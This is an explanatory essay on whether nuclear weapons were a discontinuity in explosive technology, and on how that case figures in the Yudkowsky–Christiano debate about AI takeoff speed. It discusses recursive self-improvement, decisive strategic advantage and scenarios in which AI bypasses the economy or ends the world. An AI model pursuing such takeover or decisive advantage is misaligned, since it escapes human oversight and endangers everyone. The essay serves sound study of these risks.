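The atomic bomb also had a clear advantage in delivery, because it needed far fewer aircraft. *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein 2014) compares the atomic raids with the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945. More than 330 B-29 bombers attacked Tokyo over several hours, burned about 15 square miles and killed around 100,000 people. At Hiroshima, one B-29 carried the bomb and a few others accompanied it or checked the weather, and the attack killed between 90,000 and 160,000 people. Wellerstein estimates that the same bomb on Tokyo would have destroyed only about 5 square miles but killed two to four times as many people as the firebombing. Grace notes that the aircraft and crews appear to have cost much more than the bombs they carried, so comparing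 only the cost of explosives leaves out most of the saving.

Christiano's rough comparison includes the cost of delivery. He takes a firebombing cost of £5,000 per death, or perhaps $10,000, from a thesis on the subject, and assumes about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. Killing that many people by firebombing would have cost about $1 billion. Matching two atomic bombs would have cost about $2 billion, close to the $1.89 billion cost of the Manhattan Project, so he judges the two methods about equal in cost during the war. By 1950 the United States had more than a hundred bombs, and he estimates that nuclear bombing was then about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

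The tenfold figure looks cautious. Including the Manhattan Project, a hundred bombs at $25 million each would cost about $44 million apiece before adding any aircraft, less than a twentieth of the cost of firebombing. But the figure assumes that every bomb would reach a crowded city, and the early ones were so heavy that only slow bombers could carry them. Christiano was also unsure how to convert from pounds. If the thesis uses wartime pounds, which were worth about four dollars, firebombing cost twice as much as he assumed. He presented his estimates as a rough understanding for others to correct, and they are best read as evidence that the advantage grew quickly after 1945, not as a measurement of its size.

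### Why progress might be smooth

The cost figures matter to AI Impacts because some theories of technological progress predict smooth improvement in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in energy per kilogram. The commenter who argued with Korzekwa complained that one can always find some metric on which a technology improved smoothly. That is true, but energy per dollar was not an arbitrary choice, because Grace used it to test two theories.

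Grace rejects one explanation, that people undertake projects as soon as they are worth the cost. If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, a project that is a wonderful deal this year was already a good deal last year, so somebody would have done it then. New technologies could still be suddenly much better, but only if they were also very expensive, so nothing would suddenly be a great bargain. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they were abruptly more powerful and enormously expensive. But the theory requires people to have been waiting for the price to fall, and nobody had considered a nuclear weapon in 1930 and decided that it cost too much. A few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it impossible, and once governments took the idea seriously, they immediately judged it worth a noticeable share of GDP.

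Part of the theory could still hold if her later suggestion about haste is right. If the United States kept paying for speed until the bomb was no better value than older weapons, we would expect roughly equal costs. But most of the extra spending went into the factories, so it should show up in the total cost of the program rather than in the cost of one more bomb. Haste would therefore explain Christiano's wartime comparison better than it explains the similar prices of TNT and an additional bomb, which may just be luck.

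The other theory is that progress is smooth on the measures people work hardest to improve, because there are plenty of small improvements to find. Grace thinks the nuclear case gives this some support, since people cared more about the cost of explosions than the weight of explosives, and the jump came in explosive power per unit weight. AI Impacts found similar evidence in its work on light intensity, where the argon flash produced a large jump in something hardly anyone was trying to improve.

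The support for this theory is weak, though. Bomber crews cared a lot about weight, and a few prices from 1918 and 1945 can't establish that the cost of explosive energy had been falling smoothly. Energy per dollar is also only a proxy for what a military wants, which is closer to destruction per dollar or the chance of winning the war. Grace generally expects smoother progress on measures closer to what people value, but she suspected that nuclear weapons might be an exception because one plane could now do the work of many. If Christiano's estimate for 1950 is even roughly right, the cost of destroying a city fell about tenfold in five years, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

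## How the case is used and contested in the AI takeoff debate

Writers on AI draw two different analogies from nuclear weapons, and in January 2015 Grace warned readers not to confuse them. Yudkowsky compares a self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, the stack of uranium in an early reactor. Adding material does very little until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the chain reaction runs much faster than the people building the pile can act. An AI's improvements to itself might likewise achieve little until it reaches a certain level, after which each improvement quickly leads to the next. The other analogy is with the historical 2,400-fold jump in explosive energy per kilogram. Grace argues that this jump has no obvious counterpart in AI, because it came from moving between two natural sources of energy with nothing in between.

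A runaway reaction in a single device doesn't imply a jump in the technology. Grace points out that older explosives also worked by chain reactions. A keg of gunpowder goes from inert to exploding in an instant, but explosives still improved slowly for a thousand years. A self-sustaining nuclear reaction doesn't guarantee much power either. The first reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942, initially produced about half a watt.

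Grace also doubts that critical mass explains much of the historical jump, since even a gradual rise in power over the seven years after the discovery of fission would look nearly vertical on a thousand-year chart. The apparent conflict with her other post on critical mass arises because the two are about different questions. Without the threshold, a series of steadily stronger bombs might have appeared over those years, which would hardly change the chart but would have given people at the time much more warning.

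The two analogies are more closely related for AI than for bombs. A chain reaction in a pile produces heat, whereas a chain reaction of self-improvement would produce better AI, so it would appear directly as a jump in the technology. Yudkowsky's comparison could therefore support an abrupt takeoff, but only with evidence that self-improvement has a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction, which the history of explosives doesn't provide.

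### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in September 2021, Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the neutron multiplication factor, which is roughly the number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a pile starts with $N_0$ neutrons and the factor is $k$, then after $n$ generations it has

$$N_n = N_0 k^n.$$

A nuclear chain reaction can die out in one pile and run away in another that is almost identical. Suppose each pile starts with a million neutrons. After ten thousand generations, a pile where the number of neutrons changes by a factor of 0.999 per generation has about 45 left, while one with a factor of 1.001 has about 22 billion.

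Christiano answers that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. In his conversation with Yudkowsky a week later, he imagined measuring how long an AI would need to improve itself to far beyond human level without human help. He guessed that this time would halve every year. Both agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years before. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on Christiano's guess the gap is about 13 years, and the slower AI would have finished long before the faster one existed.

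Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher in the conversation, suggested that the main disagreement was over how long the first AI able to do the task at all would take. Yudkowsky seemed to expect that it would take a short time, while Christiano expected that it would take a long time and that later AIs would get steadily faster. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main dispute. Physicists can calculate the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, but nobody has a comparable number for AI, so the analogy describes what a threshold would do but doesn't show that AI has one.

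### The biggest exception to gradual progress

The dispute is older than the explosives study. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did.

In 2018, Christiano made his own case for a gradual takeoff. He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and so usually comes first, and that a slightly worse AI would affect the world almost as much as the best one. He also made the testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it doubles within a single year.

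Christiano thought this pattern had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but he thought the exception was predictable. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that making a nuclear weapon weaker or less reliable doesn't make it cheaper, so there is no easy, inferior version to build first. Christiano said he would be largely persuaded of a jump in AI if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as this one.

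He considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best of them. Their brains are fairly similar, but only humans build reactors. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky answered that evolution still came across a small set of changes with enormous consequences, so developers might too. The comparison is better evidence about intelligence than anything in the history of explosives, but it is also a single case.

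### Precursors that hardly worked

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that they have to be weaker working versions of the final product. An hour before the Chicago pile went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 airplane, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a system can contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights without having anything like 95% of the effect. Asked for historical examples, he listed fission weapons, the Wright brothers, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2.

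Christiano thought most of these supported his side. The first airplane had to get much better before it mattered, and as it improved, aviation came to look like an ordinary industry. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would resemble nuclear weapons, and Christiano told him it would resemble computers, cars, solar panels or "basically anything else". He considered Yudkowsky's case "the outer limit of what looks plausible", in which someone can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage.

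In Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion of the Manhattan Project, Christiano said it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was spending so heavily on weapons. He expects surprises to become rarer as an industry grows, because more people are already working on every promising idea. But he then corrected himself, noting that the United States accounted for only about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the bomb for only a couple of percent of American munitions spending. These figures support Yudkowsky's earlier argument that large sums can be spent in a field without going to the approach that matters, since nearly all military spending in 1943 went to things other than fission.

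The two also disagreed about AlphaGo, and Christiano did a calculation much like those of AI Impacts. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's best program of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so it came 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. He attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the previous records. If he is right, jumps like this should become less common as AI spending grows.

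Yudkowsky said he expected AI to be different from earlier technologies and would worry about it far less if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, so his argument didn't depend on the nuclear case.

### Arguing from the Sun

A fictional dialogue between two researchers in 1870, written in response to the 2021 debate, is about whether anyone could have argued for the jump in explosives before the discovery of fission. The gradualist expects chemists to keep making slightly better explosives. The catastrophist cites Lord Kelvin's calculation that a Sun powered by its own gravitational collapse could not have shone for nearly as long as geologists believed the Earth had existed. From this, the catastrophist concludes that the Sun must have an unknown source of energy, and that it would be a strange coincidence if that source were about as powerful as dynamite.

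The Sun's energy output supports the catastrophist's view. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram of its mass. Over 100 million years, a modest age by geologists' standards, that adds up to roughly 600,000 megajoules per kilogram, which is more than 100,000 times the energy of TNT, and gravity could explain only part of it.

However, the Sun's 0.0002 watts per kilogram is thousands of times less than a human body gives off. As one commenter objected, nothing about the Sun suggested that people could release its energy all at once. The catastrophist also couldn't say when the discovery would come. Another commenter suspected hindsight, since people in the nineteenth century could have argued just as confidently for personal jetpacks or routine travel to Mars. A careful thinker in 1870 could have concluded that a far denser source of energy existed, but not that it would make a bomb,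 let alone that the first bomb would use it efficiently.

In the AI version of the argument, the human brain replaces the Sun. The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, and the dispute is over whether it works on different principles from present AI or on the same principles at a larger scale. The dialogue's author acknowledged a key difference between the two cases. Kelvin's calculation ruled out familiar energy sources for the Sun, but nobody has a similar proof that scaling up existing AI can't produce human-level intelligence.

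Participants in the 2021 debate also argued about how much weight to give history. One imagined aliens telling people in 1800 that new physics would allow bombs that could destroy cities, and argued that even a little uncertain physics would be more useful for estimating the bombs' power than a long list of ships and buildings. Another mostly agreed, but would still start with the historical rate of jumps, perhaps 5%, and move away from it on learning that new physics was involved. He saw no comparable fact about AI. A third worried that without such a starting point, he would have to give more than a 5% chance to every startup with a plausible plan to revolutionize its industry.

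### Which graph counts?

Gradualists who choose the metric after the event can almost always find one that makes a change look continuous. In the 2022 discussion of Korzekwa's study of new technologies, a critic called this "reference class tennis" and countered with the first transatlantic telegraph, which cut the time to send a message more than ten-million-fold as soon as it was turned on. The critic added that if people survive an abrupt takeoff, some economics blogger will draw a curve through the successive versions of the AI and declare that the takeoff was continuous. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in 2021, saying that someone could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, perhaps by dividing the destruction by the spending of the whole industry.

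The complaint is fair, because AI Impacts' results for explosives depend heavily on the choice of metric. Nuclear bombs are thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram but show no clear gain in energy per dollar. Korzekwa answered that he was describing what usually happens, not a law, and that the history of nuclear weapons should make people more worried about AI.

The remedy is to name the metric in advance, as Christiano did with world output, because the gradual view is hard to refute if its supporters can pick the metric afterward. But Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble agreeing on a bet about output. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output on trend until an AI is powerful enough to bypass the economy. He could then win only when the world ended, as Christiano pointed out, so the abrupt view is hard to refute before it is too late to matter.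 Christiano also complained that a theory that predicts nothing unusual until the very end shouldn't get credit for surprises along the way.

### Four years with a monopoly

Even an undisputed jump in one metric may not bring power. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* tentatively claims that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a decisive strategic advantage, but that a two-year lead probably would not. Christiano thought any other technology would require a much longer lead, and he asked people who knew the history better to correct him.

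The United States had almost exactly that lead. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon on August 29, 1949, 49 months after the Trinity test. In that time, the United States did not impose its terms on the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb.

Several commenters doubted that the United States could have turned its nuclear lead into a decisive advantage. One put the American stockpile at fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and another put it at barely a dozen, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance. The bombers that carried them were slow and increasingly vulnerable to jet fighters. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe, and much of the Soviet nuclear program was in secret locations. The Americans also didn't know how long their lead would last, and some planners expected the Soviet Union to need 10 or 20 years to catch up.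 One commenter guessed that a decisive advantage would have required a ten-year lead. Another argued that a four-year lead in fighter aircraft or tanks would also have decided the war, so nuclear weapons were not so special.

The main reply is that the stockpile was small because the United States chose not to press its advantage. If it had kept up wartime production and maintained its bombs, a few successful raids on Moscow and the main centers of war production might have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann did favor attacking before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. But the bombers might not have got through, and the Soviet Union had just kept fighting through enormous losses in World War II. Nobody can settle what would have happened, but a 2,400-fold gain in energy per kilogram clearly wasn't enough without many bombs, a reliable way to deliver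 them and the will to use them.

One commenter concluded that the bomb is a poor analogy for AI because software doesn't have this production delay. The United States took years to produce bombs in quantity, but a developer can copy a finished program immediately. If so, a lead much shorter than four years could be decisive, although the copies would still need chips to run on. Easy copying also makes a lead harder to keep, because rivals can make copies too. Soviet spies stole many of the core technologies for the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own fissile material. Someone who stole an advanced AI and had enough chips could use it the same day.

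### AI progress on the same scale

AI Impacts' scale gives odd results when a technology improves very fast. Suppose that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling 13-fold a year, and that it then falls 2,400-fold at once, matching the jump in explosives. On that trend, the jump would be worth

$$\frac{\ln 2400}{\ln 13} \approx 3.0 \text{ years}.$$

AI Impacts counts only jumps of ten years or more, so this 2,400-fold drop in the cost of running AI would not appear in its results. The cost would have to fall about 138 billion-fold in one step to qualify. For explosives, a 2,400-fold improvement equals nearly seven thousand years of earlier progress, because they had been improving so slowly. But anyone with a fixed budget could suddenly run that much more AI, which would matter a great deal whatever the trend had been. A discontinuity that is small in years is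 therefore not very reassuring in a field that moves that fast.

A takeoff could also be very fast without any discontinuity. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this point about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace. In an example Christiano gave in his conversation with Yudkowsky, AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, and then the doublings take six months, three months and so on. Eleven of these faster doublings, about a 2,000-fold gain, would fit into just under a year. Yet the first would be only six months ahead of the old trend, and AI Impacts treats repeated fast progress as a new trend, so no single step would stand out as a discontinuity.

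The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that smooth curves don't show when dangerous abilities will appear. The Chicago pile illustrates this well, because its multiplication factor rose smoothly as workers added layers, and the shape of the curve gave no sign that 1 was special. But Enrico Fermi's team still predicted almost exactly which layer would make the pile critical, because they knew from theory that this would happen when the factor reached 1.
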